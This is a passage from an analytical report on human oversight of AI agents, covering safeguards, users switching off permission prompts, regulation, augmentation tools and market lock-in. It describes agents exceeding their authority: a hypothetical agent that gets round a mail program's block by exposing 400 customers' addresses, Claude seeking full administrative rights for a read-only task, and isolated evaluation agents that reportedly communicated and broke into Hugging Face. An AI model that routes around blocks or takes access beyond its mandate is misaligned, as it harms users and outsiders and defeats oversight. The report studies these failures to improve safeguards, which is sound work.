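8. Email the letters.
9. Record the date of each letter.
10. Report back to the manager.

Four things go wrong. The plan treats only contracts signed this year as fixing prices, although some older ones do too. At step 3, the agent applies the increase twice to 12 customers. At step 4, it overwrites the staff's notes on some customers. At step 8, the mail program blocks the agent from sending 400 separate messages, so the agent sends one message that shows every customer's address to all the others.

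| Fault | Plan review | Checkpoint on prices | Checkpoint on letters | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumption about contracts | Catches it if the manager knows about the older contracts | May catch it | May catch it | Repairs the database, but not the letters |
| Double increase | Cannot catch it | Catches it if the manager sees an affected price | May catch it | Repairs the database, but not the letters |
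| Overwritten notes | Cannot catch it | Cannot catch it | Misses it, because the letters don't include the notes | Restores the notes once someone notices |
| Exposed addresses | Cannot catch it | Cannot catch it | Cannot catch it | Cannot repair it |

The design of a checkpoint can matter as much as its position. If the first checkpoint shows the manager 20 customers at random, there is only about a 46% chance that they include at least one of the 12 wrong prices. If it lists the largest percentage increases first, all 12 appear at the top.

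If a member of staff notices a week later that the notes are missing, the firm needs to restore the notes alone, because returning the whole database to the rollback point would erase the new prices and a week of other changes.

None of the four features could have prevented or undone the exposure of the addresses, because the agent improvised after the last checkpoint and nobody can unsend the message. A mail program that blocked any message to more than a few outside addresses would have prevented the exposure, whether or not the manager was paying attention.

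## What weakens oversight features over time, and what can hold them in place

A mail program that blocks mass emails protects a small firm only while the block stays on. The firm's manager may switch it off after it stops a legitimate newsletter, or the program's maker may drop it in an update. Even a block that stays on may fail against a more capable agent.

### Users switch safeguards off

In June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, according to Anthropic. At some point, 62% of users had used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a request to run a command. The 62% includes people who turned off prompts for just one harmless type of command, so the 25% better indicates how often prompts were missing altogether.

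Many users had also weakened the prompts without switching them off. Almost half (49.5%) had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Some rules allow nearly everything. For example, a rule that allows any command beginning with `python` lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files. Anthropic gives figures of 43% for such rules and another 5% for rules that allow every command, but does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, about half of users had given their agent almost unlimited permission, and in the second, about a quarter had. Many probably wanted to stop answering the same question.

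Bypassing lowers the catch rate across all sessions:

overall catch rate = share of dangerous actions the safeguard covers × catch rate where it is on

Suppose a safeguard stops 89% of dangerous commands, as auto mode did in Anthropic's experiment. If a quarter of all dangerous commands occur in sessions that bypass it, the overall catch rate falls to 67%, and the share that gets through triples from 11% to 33%. Bypassing a weak safeguard makes much less difference. If people reading prompts catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands, the same bypassing lowers the overall rate to about 10%.

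A safeguard that interrupts people less may protect more of them, because fewer will turn it off. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who wanted the speed of bypassing prompts but chose auto mode because it offered some protection. Auto mode also suspends users' broadest rules while it is on. Owners of cars with starter interlocks had no such compromise, and many disconnected the device.

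### Makers gain from longer unattended work

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. Users who had already chosen another default could keep it. In late October, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps. The published test results all come from Claude Code, so they are weaker evidence for the October change, which also affects people who use Claude for non-programming work.

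Anthropic had commercial reasons for the change as well as safety ones. It reports that team and enterprise customers who chose auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes) than those who didn't, though keen adopters may have submitted more anyway. Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as under the previous default. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests.

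More output means more exposure (N in the harm identity), but the better catch rate probably outweighs it here. For obviously dangerous commands like those in Anthropic's experiment, agents would have to take nearly eight times as many actions to cancel out that improvement. The margin is smaller for actions that go beyond what the user intended, because automatic reviewers often miss them.

Companies have a commercial reason to build safeguards that let agents run longer. Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on some plans for the extra computing that automatic review requires. Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid features that make agents stop, such as checkpoints and clarifying questions. If one company adds more stops, programmers can easily switch to a competitor's agent, so these features are the most likely to need outside support.

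### Overseers lose skill and awareness

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents erodes the abilities a good overseer needs. It builds on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator still has to take over when something unusual goes wrong.

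The cited research covers several different effects. In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task with varying amounts of automation. People who had relied on full automation understood the situation less well than those who worked manually, and took longer to decide what to do when the automation failed. This loss of awareness can happen within one session.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for a longer-lasting loss of skill among doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopies. Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain some of the fall. The AI highlighted suspicious areas while the doctor stayed in control. This counts as augmentation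 by the definitions used here, so skill loss may affect both paradigms.

Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. Those using ChatGPT showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. This may only mean they were doing less of the work at the time, and it is weak evidence of lasting harm.

None of these studies followed people for months as they oversaw agents, so the conclusion that "oversight degrades the overseer" is a plausible extrapolation. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must follow and authorise as they happen.

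Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could make later agents harder to oversee. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, but a tired user is more likely to approve a confident plan that is easy to skim. If developers train the next model on these approvals, it learns to write more such plans, and users find even fewer faults. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and do not measure it in a real product.

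Developers and employers can both help keep oversight from weakening. A developer could have reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's, or ask them what evidence would change their mind. An employer could schedule breaks, rotate staff, have people regularly do the work without AI, and make someone who does not benefit from the result responsible for approving it.

Employers can also plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way. Planting errors gives a direct estimate of the catch rate, but a small sample leaves a wide margin of error. If a reviewer catches 40 out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be between 67% and 89%. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the data to judge performance.

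Several of these remedies add friction, which users tend to remove and makers have little reason to keep. Mitchell and colleagues themselves cite early evidence that people dislike designs that reduce overreliance. Breaks, rotations and planted errors are likely to last longer because an employer can maintain them without relying on the reviewer's judgement in the moment.

### Models change faster than anyone can test them

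METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task an agent can handle. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in human expert time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the horizon at around 50 minutes for leading models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks. They estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months, which means it grows roughly tenfold a year.

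The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

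Longer tasks spread a reviewer's attention more thinly. Someone who spends ten minutes checking the result of a one-hour task, and the same ten minutes on a 27-hour task, gives the longer task only about 22 seconds per hour of work. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

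A safeguard for agents needs a new test with each model, since a new model may take different actions or find different ways around an obstacle, whereas a seat belt that worked in a test in 1975 still worked in 2005. Test results for agents may be out of date within weeks. Anthropic compared resistance to prompt injection in the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. By the time it published the results on 7 August, OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic reviewer that could change them.

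If the current trend continued, the length of tasks agents can handle would grow about a hundredfold while an evaluator collected two years of agent incidents.

Technical limits outside the agent should stay effective longer than prompts or reviewers. An account without permission to delete records can't delete them, whichever model is using it. But a capable agent may find a way around such limits. METR's investigation found that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a cybersecurity evaluation communicated with each other and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

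### A crash test and a fatality register for agents

Car regulators could set a standard, test whether a car met it and count deaths afterwards. A crash test for an agent would use the product as sold, with its current model and default settings. Testers would give it ordinary tasks that contain hidden hazards. In one case at Anthropic, Claude responded to a request for read-only access to billing data by trying to assign a role with full administrative control. A test could reproduce that situation and record whether the safeguards stopped the agent.

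Testers would also need to count the harmless actions the safeguards blocked, because a product that blocked everything would otherwise get a perfect score. They would keep the hazards secret so that makers couldn't train for them, and would use many different ones. The 720 prompt injections that failed against Claude in auto mode, for instance, were only 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, attacks could still succeed in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

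Features that rely on people are harder to test. An imprecise crash-test dummy delayed the passive-restraint rule for cars, and nobody has yet defined a standard user for testing an agent. Anthropic's testers and Yan's participants worked under very different conditions and had very different catch rates. A regulator would have to specify how experienced the test users are, how many prompts they have answered and how well they know the task. Passive safeguards avoid much of this problem, which is another reason to base standards on them.

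A register of agent incidents would record the model, the safeguards in use, whether a person approved the action, the damage, whether anyone could undo it and who suffered it. It should include harm to outsiders, such as the customers whose addresses the small firm exposed. Regulators would also need the total number of agent actions, just as they use miles driven for cars, to tell whether fewer incidents mean that agents are becoming safer or just that people are using them less.

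A register of road crashes can use death as an obvious threshold for what to record. A register for AI agents would need an agreed threshold, such as any irreversible loss above a certain sum, and would still miss harm that nobody noticed.

Existing laws and other outside pressures provide only parts of this system.

| Source of pressure | What it requires | Nearest equivalent of a crash test | Nearest equivalent of a fatality register |
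|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A feature | Checks against technical standards, once these are ready | Makers' reports of serious incidents |
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Disclosure, plus an audit in Illinois | The Illinois audit, from 2028 | Reports of critical safety incidents |
| Liability | A result, which a court judges after harm | Expert evidence that a safer design was possible | Court files and insurance claims |
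| Outside evaluators | Usually only disclosure | Hidden hazards in the product on sale | The maker's logs, if it gives access |
| Purchasers | Features, or results if the contract sets them | Errors that the purchaser plants | The purchaser's own logs |

### Laws on oversight and disclosure

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which applies to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, comes closest to a legal duty to provide oversight features. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, people must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, intervene, and override or reverse what the system does. They must also be able to guard against relying on it too much. The article requires effective oversight but sets no minimum catch rate. A prompt that people approve without reading might therefore satisfy a checklist of features, unless technical standards also require evidence that it works.

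The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to the law firm Steptoe, high-risk systems in listed uses must now comply from 2 December 2027, and those built into products already covered by certain EU safety laws from 2 August 2028. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL names employment screening, credit scoring and education among the listed uses, whose original deadline was 2 August 2026. The deadlines were postponed partly because technical standards were late, according to a text from the Council of the EU.

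Many ordinary agents will probably remain outside Article 14 even then. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines make a system's intended purpose decisive in whether it counts as high-risk. An agent sold for moving customer records or writing code would not usually qualify, however much damage it could do.

Some duties apply instead to the models behind such agents. The European Commission says autonomy and tool use can decide whether a general-purpose model is classed as a systemic risk. If it is, its maker must manage risks that include the model's use in agents. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

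The main US state laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, requires them to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits from 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require such audits.

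These laws could reveal that a company failed to follow its own published framework, but they do not require prompts, checkpoints or rollback. They also focus on extreme harm. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The small firm's lost records would never appear in such a register, nor would thousands of similar losses. The 1966 car safety act went further because it led to standards for the product itself.

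### Liability, evaluators and purchasers

Liability gives AI companies a reason to prevent harm but leaves the method to them. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A judgment for the state could make companies keep safeguards they would otherwise remove, but companies release new models faster than courts decide cases.

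Small losses are less likely to reach a court. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets individuals claim for injury, damaged property and corrupted private data, but excludes data used for professional purposes. So a small firm would probably have to rely on its contract with the agent's maker.

Liability can also preserve an ineffective feature. A permission prompt records that the user approved an action, which may help the maker's defence even if such prompts rarely stop anything. The Gusto engineer who uses auto mode accepts that the user is responsible, saying "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens."

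Outside evaluators can test a product without the maker's permission if they use the version on public sale, as the company Trajectory Labs did in the prompt injection tests. But they need the maker's cooperation to see its incident logs, and the maker may limit what they can publish. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered. The assessment concerned how much AI speeds up research, not oversight features, but evaluators who wanted to publish incident rates could face similar restrictions.

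Purchasers can hold a feature in place against both their own staff and the maker's changes of default. An administrator can fix the permission mode for a whole organisation, turn auto mode off or add actions that its reviewer must never approve. Vorwerck describes several companies that use such controls:

- Engineers at Nuro block the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and everything inside it.
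- A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.
- Gusto routes agents' connections to other tools through a system that limits what they can do.

Anthropic chose these customers to promote auto mode, so they may be more careful than most. They also have engineers who can configure an agent, while the small firm mostly has to accept the defaults. Large buyers could help smaller ones by demanding features that makers then include for everyone.

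In 1964 Congress required the US government to set safety standards for the cars it bought, and regulators later drew on these for the first national standards. A government could similarly refuse to buy AI agents whose safeguards had not passed an independent test on the current model, without waiting for a law that covered every agent.

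## What a rival augmentation paradigm consists of and how well it performs

Contesting can work only if people have an alternative to agents. Many agent products have a mode in which the AI answers questions or drafts plans without changing anything, but companies still design and sell them as agents, and users can switch back with a click. A rival paradigm would need products that differ from agents in at least four ways.

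| | Agent | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the goal | The person states it once, and the agent works out what it requires | The person keeps it and can revise it at each decision |
| Unit of interaction | A whole task | One question, comparison or decision |
| What the maker optimises the product for | Finished tasks with few interruptions | The quality of the person's decisions |
| How evaluators measure success | Tasks completed and time saved | The quality of the result, and what the person understands and can do afterwards |

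The idea dates back to at least 1960, when the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider proposed a close partnership between people and computers. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart set out a research programme for "augmenting human intellect".

The measure of success is probably the hardest of the four to meet. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) judges a tool by what its users can do once they no longer have it. People who navigate with a map keep some knowledge of the area, while satellite navigation gives directions without showing how it chose them. A language model can work either way, depending on whether users reconstruct and check its answers or just accept them, so a product doesn't count as augmentation just because it has a chat window.

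Krakauer also argues that people who are unsure what they want can end up letting the tool set their goal. If the small firm's manager asks an AI system which customers are worth keeping and accepts its list, the manager has in effect adopted the system's definition of "worth keeping".

### A tool that directs the technician and one that advises

The economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) address the same choice in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. They want AI that makes human skills more valuable, and they divide technologies into five kinds.

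| Kind of technology | What it does | Example | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Makes workers better at tasks they already do | Electric cable stripper | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Improves existing machines | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Ambiguous |
| Automation | Moves tasks from workers to machines | Cable-installing robot | No |
| Expertise-levelling | Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | Blood oximeter | Ambiguous |
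| New task-creating | Creates work that needs new expertise | Fibre-optic cabling | Yes |

They illustrate the differences with three imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance. The Automator uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide a worker with no special training through inspections and repairs. The Assistant helps trained technicians by analysing their photographs, data and notes, asking further questions, and recommending tests and repairs. Liftoff helps aircraft technicians learn to maintain spacecraft.

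The rough test from the first section, which asked whether the AI keeps working while the person is at lunch, doesn't work well for the Automator. The Automator would stop, because it needs the worker to carry out each step, but it chooses every step itself. Whether an AI augments a person therefore depends more on who chooses the steps than on who carries them out.

Training matters for safety too. If the Automator misdiagnoses a fault, an untrained worker is unlikely to notice, whereas a trained technician might reject the same advice from the Assistant. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that an automation tool has to be nearly flawless, while a collaborative tool can be useful even if it makes mistakes. But a collaborative tool that makes mistakes is useful only if its users can recognise them.

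Some real tools resemble the Assistant. Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment company, has one that drafts maintenance recommendations for engineers to correct, and it has reportedly halved the time they spend on reports. At the US patent office, almost 80% of examiners had used an AI search feature by June 2024. These figures measure speed and popularity, and don't show that decisions improved. Stronger evidence comes from a Chinese delivery platform, which gave couriers with hearing impairments a chatbot that converts between speech and text. Their customer reviews had been worse than other couriers', and the chatbot closed the gap.

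Acemoglu and colleagues describe pro-worker AI as a different vision for using AI, not a different technology. They compare an assistant that helps cleaners plan and check their work with the app that Amazon uses to manage delivery drivers. They guess that the technology is much the same, but the assistant is meant to support workers' autonomy and the app to control them. If so, companies can build augmentation tools from existing models, but an employer can also turn a tool that advises workers into one that directs them without changing the model.

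### Is "pro-worker" well defined?

The economist Joshua Gans finds a contradiction in the definition of a pro-worker technology, which has to expand what workers can do and also make their expertise more valuable. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and it becomes less scarce as more people acquire it. Gans points out that education has the same effect, and nobody concludes that universal education is bad for workers. He also doubts that anyone can reliably predict a technology's effects, and would start by identifying what the market fails to price.

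The maintenance example largely supports him. If the Assistant lets junior technicians do repairs that only senior ones could do before, the juniors can earn more, but the seniors face new competition. Total pay might fall, or it might rise if cheaper maintenance leads airlines to fly more planes and hire more technicians, and the Assistant's design doesn't determine which will happen.

Even Liftoff counts as pro-worker only because hardly anyone maintains spacecraft yet. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that a later version could create new competitors for today's trainees, so essentially the same software could fall into another category as the labour market changed.

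The criticism is weaker when applied to augmentation as a safety strategy. Someone who watched technicians for a day could see whether they or the software chose the repairs, without forecasting wages. A foundation that wants to reduce harm from agents should therefore ask who makes the decisions and treat the effect on pay as a separate question.

### A predictor without goals

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, proposes a more radical alternative. It wants to train a new kind of model, Scientist AI, that has no goals of its own. The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, for example, the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" gets a probability of 0.05.

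The design begins with the training data. Ordinary language models learn to continue human text, so they may also learn to imitate the aims of the people who wrote it. LawZero would instead label direct measurements, the output of executed code and proven results as facts, and treat nearly everything else as a record of what somebody said. A forecast about global warming, for example, would enter the data as a claim with a source, and the Predictor would have to estimate whether the claim is true rather than repeat it.

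LawZero would then train the Predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from some starting assumptions and all the data. Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that a prediction's effects on the world must not influence training. Otherwise the model could learn to make its own predictions come true. LawZero's example is a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match. A model that learns only from a fixed record gains nothing by influencing events in this way.

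A good Predictor's answers should also be consistent with each other. Suppose it puts the chance of a storm at 20%, and the chance of a cancelled flight at 50% with a storm and 10% without one. The overall chance of a cancellation is then:

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18

If the Predictor gives 30% when asked directly, at least one of its probabilities is wrong. *Latent Coherence* (2026) applies this kind of check to current language models, which don't receive LawZero's training.

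Finally, a guardrail decides whether to release each answer. The Predictor estimates the chance of harm both if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system gives no answer. The formal version compares the odds of harm in the two cases. If the chance of harm were 1% with the answer withheld, releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by about 42.

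Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that this process is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To get serious harm past the guardrail, a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. If it had to make a particular error on each of 20 questions, and each error independently had a one in ten chance, the chance of making all 20 would be one in 10²⁰.

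Real errors are not independent, so the argument depends on training never pushing the Predictor towards the dangerous pattern. Consequence-invariance is meant to ensure this. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, given assumptions about how training proceeds and how rare such Predictors are to begin with. LawZero accepts that the assumptions need testing.

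The argument covers hidden goals in the Predictor, but not unintentional errors, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that people build on top of it. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, the guardrail may miss it. Bengio and colleagues also specify what the labelling of the training data must achieve but give no complete method for doing it, and labelling as much text as modern models need could be difficult.

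LawZero's results so far are mainly theoretical. It also lists an experiment in which existing language models could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, but this did not test the Predictor. LawZero (2026) reports that the chip company NVIDIA donated computing power in July 2026 to train and evaluate core components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

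Scientist AI could serve both strategies. Its first planned use is as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's action would cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. This counts as shaping because agents keep doing the work while the guardrail raises the catch rate. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also describes a research tool that would suggest hypotheses and estimate probabilities. If scientists used it to make their own decisions instead of handing the work to an agent, that would be contesting. Someone would still have to build a product around it for most office work, because a probability alone is useful only to people who know what to ask.

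### People with AI compared with AI alone

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined experiments on generative AI from 420 papers, the largest body of evidence on performance. They expressed each difference in standard deviations to compare studies that measured different things.

| Comparison | Their 2024 analysis | October 2026 | Results behind the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
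| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, against the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 | 171 |

If scores follow a bell curve, +0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. But −0.35 means the average combination does better than only about 36% of results from the person or the AI alone, whichever is stronger. The two analyses hardly overlap, and the 2024 one covered mostly older kinds of AI, so the pattern is not limited to one generation of AI.

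*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reproduces an example from the 2024 analysis that shows how both results can be true. People alone were right 55% of the time, people with AI 69%, and AI alone 73%. The AI helped people a lot, but they lost some of the benefit because they were poor at judging when to trust it.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that in the 2024 analysis, people and AI together beat either one alone when the people were better at the task than the AI. This is a serious problem for contesting, because people will be better than AI at fewer tasks as models improve.

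However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to augmentation. Researchers identify the better performer after seeing the scores, while an office manager has to choose in advance. Picking the higher of two uncertain scores also tends to overstate the winner's ability. An AI system that beats people at answering test questions may still do more damage when it can send emails and delete records.

Other limitations could make augmentation look better than it is. Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to publish, so many of the models they tested are probably weaker than current ones. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

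Results varied widely between studies, which suggests that design matters. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled a different part of the task. In the small firm, for instance, the software could match the database fields while the manager judged the possible duplicates. Explanations from the AI were also associated with larger gains over people working alone. These findings are exploratory, and the studies may have differed in other ways.

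Augmentation can be studied more closely in medicine because doctors usually keep the final decision. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that in another trial, which tested how 92 physicians would manage patients' care, a language model raised scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case.

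Higher scores on written cases may not mean healthier patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics in 2025. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI assistance and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The assistance appeared safe, and any benefit was probably modest.

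Evidence on agents working alongside people is mixed too. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) found that when the Chinese company Alibaba introduced a customer service agent with human intervention, service became faster, but customer ratings and the rate at which customers had to try again did not change significantly overall. Customers gave higher ratings to the chats that only people could handle, so an agent may improve people's work by taking other tasks off them. In a 2025 field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, cited in *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), teams working with AI performed best.

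None of these studies compares how much harm results when people do the same live task with an augmentation tool and with a well-supervised agent. That comparison matters most for choosing between adding safety features to dominant agents and backing a rival paradigm.

### How agents affect experts' judgement

People who keep making the decisions may also understand the work better. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues gave 20 professionals at a technology company the same agent and 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. Participants were told that the data did not record who had left, so they had to construct a substitute.

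Left to itself, the agent built the substitute from the same information it then used to make predictions. The resulting model appeared more than 90% accurate, but the figure was meaningless because the reasoning was circular. Eleven of the 15 participants who produced a trained model had this fault in their work.

Data science experts scored 51% on questions about what they had built, compared with 22% for novices, but three of the eight experts scored zero. Expertise evidently helps only people who use it during the task. The experts who understood little had left most of the work to the agent. One of them delegated it to three subagents and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

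Participants who understood their work well completed less of the task, averaging 30% compared with 76% for the others. The work of those who understood it well was somewhat more valid, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their results, though their results were no better.

The study is small, and the time limit probably exaggerates the trade-off, since the company had given job applicants several days for the same task. All the participants used an agent, so the study didn't test a product designed for augmentation. But it shows why a setting inside an agent may not be enough. People can use an agent to support their own reasoning, but under time pressure those who delegate produce more.

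*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people can also miss defects even when they actively oversee agents. Its 36 participants ran tests and inspected the agents' output, but never obtained the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident in every task, although the share of defects they found varied substantially. A good augmentation tool could point people to the missing evidence, but so could an oversight feature in an agent.

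### Do tools become agents?

Even a successful augmentation tool may eventually become an agent. The writer Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that AI systems that only inform people will lose out to ones that act, for economic and technical reasons.

The economic reason is that people are slow. If a person's decisions take up a share h of the total time, even instant software can speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/h. For example, if moving the small firm's records with an augmentation tool takes 16 hours, and the manager spends 14 of them making decisions, instant software would still leave 14 hours of work.

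To save more time, the software's maker has to take decisions away from the user. It might let the tool merge pairs of records on its own when they are 99% likely to be duplicates, and later when they are 95% likely. Each change would seem reasonable, but the tool would gradually turn into an agent.

Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong move, increasingly decided games. Eventually, people did little more than prepare openings.

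The technical reason is that a system learns more efficiently if it can choose which data to examine or which experiments to run. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by only giving answers, so the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool. *Tools want to become agents* also suggests that if someone asks a capable tool for the best plan, it may recommend letting the AI itself carry out the work.

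Several replies weaken these arguments but don't refute them. An agent that behaves like a tool may perform just as well, but it isn't as safe if it can still delete records. Bengio and colleagues accept that searching and using tools can be valuable. They would put those abilities in separate code that people can inspect, and leave the Predictor without goals. This answers part of the technical argument but not the economic one, because customers may still want an agent and companies could build one around the Predictor.

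Acemoglu and colleagues' point about reliability matters to the economic argument because Gwern expects people to prefer agents unless they are considerably worse. He acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents. METR's 27-hour time horizon means that agents fail about half of tasks that long. But they are more reliable on shorter tasks and improving quickly, so a case for augmentation that depends on their mistakes will probably get weaker.

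Chess is also an unusually favourable example for Gwern's argument, because the goal never changes and everyone can see who won. The small firm's manager knew that two customers with the same name were father and son, and no amount of computing power could have recovered that from the database alone. Augmentation should last longest where the right answer depends on what people know or want but have not written down. But an agent could ask about such things, so even this advantage depends on how well the agent recognises what it doesn't know.

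Programmers' choices so far mostly support Gwern, since far fewer of them now use only non-autonomous AI tools. But many of the agent users whom Wu and colleagues surveyed still work without agents when they want to understand a problem or practise a skill. A faster or more reliable agent is no substitute here, because people don't learn much from work they hand over.

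## What it takes to move a locked-in market towards a rival

A good augmentation tool can still lose to an agent that more people already use. Popular products tend to become more useful because their makers learn from users, other companies connect their software to them, and employers can easily hire people who know them. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. What it takes to move the market to a rival therefore depends heavily on how far ahead the dominant technology is.

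### Arthur's model of lock-in

The economist Brian Arthur modelled this process in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), a working paper that led to a widely cited article in 1989. In the model, people arrive one at a time in random order. Each chooses technology A or B, whichever has the higher payoff for them, and keeps it. Here, A can stand for agents and B for augmentation tools. If nobody else used either technology, half the adopters (type R) would prefer A and the other half (type S) would prefer B.

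| Type of adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B |
| S | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B. The terms a and b are what an adopter would get from each technology if it had no other users. Type R prefers A in that case, so a_R is larger than b_R, and type S prefers B, so b_S is larger than a_S. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds r to its payoff for type R and s to its payoff for type S.

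Let d be A's lead, n_A − n_B. An S adopter chooses B only while:

d ≤ (b_S − a_S) / s

Beyond that point, S adopters choose A even though they prefer B. Every new adopter then increases A's lead, so the market is locked in. The reverse happens if B leads by more than (a_R − b_R) / r.

Suppose r and s are both 0.5, and each type prefers its favourite by 10. The barrier is then 10 / 0.5 = 20. When A is 21 ahead, an S adopter who chose B would gain 10 from taste but lose 10.5 from having fewer fellow users.

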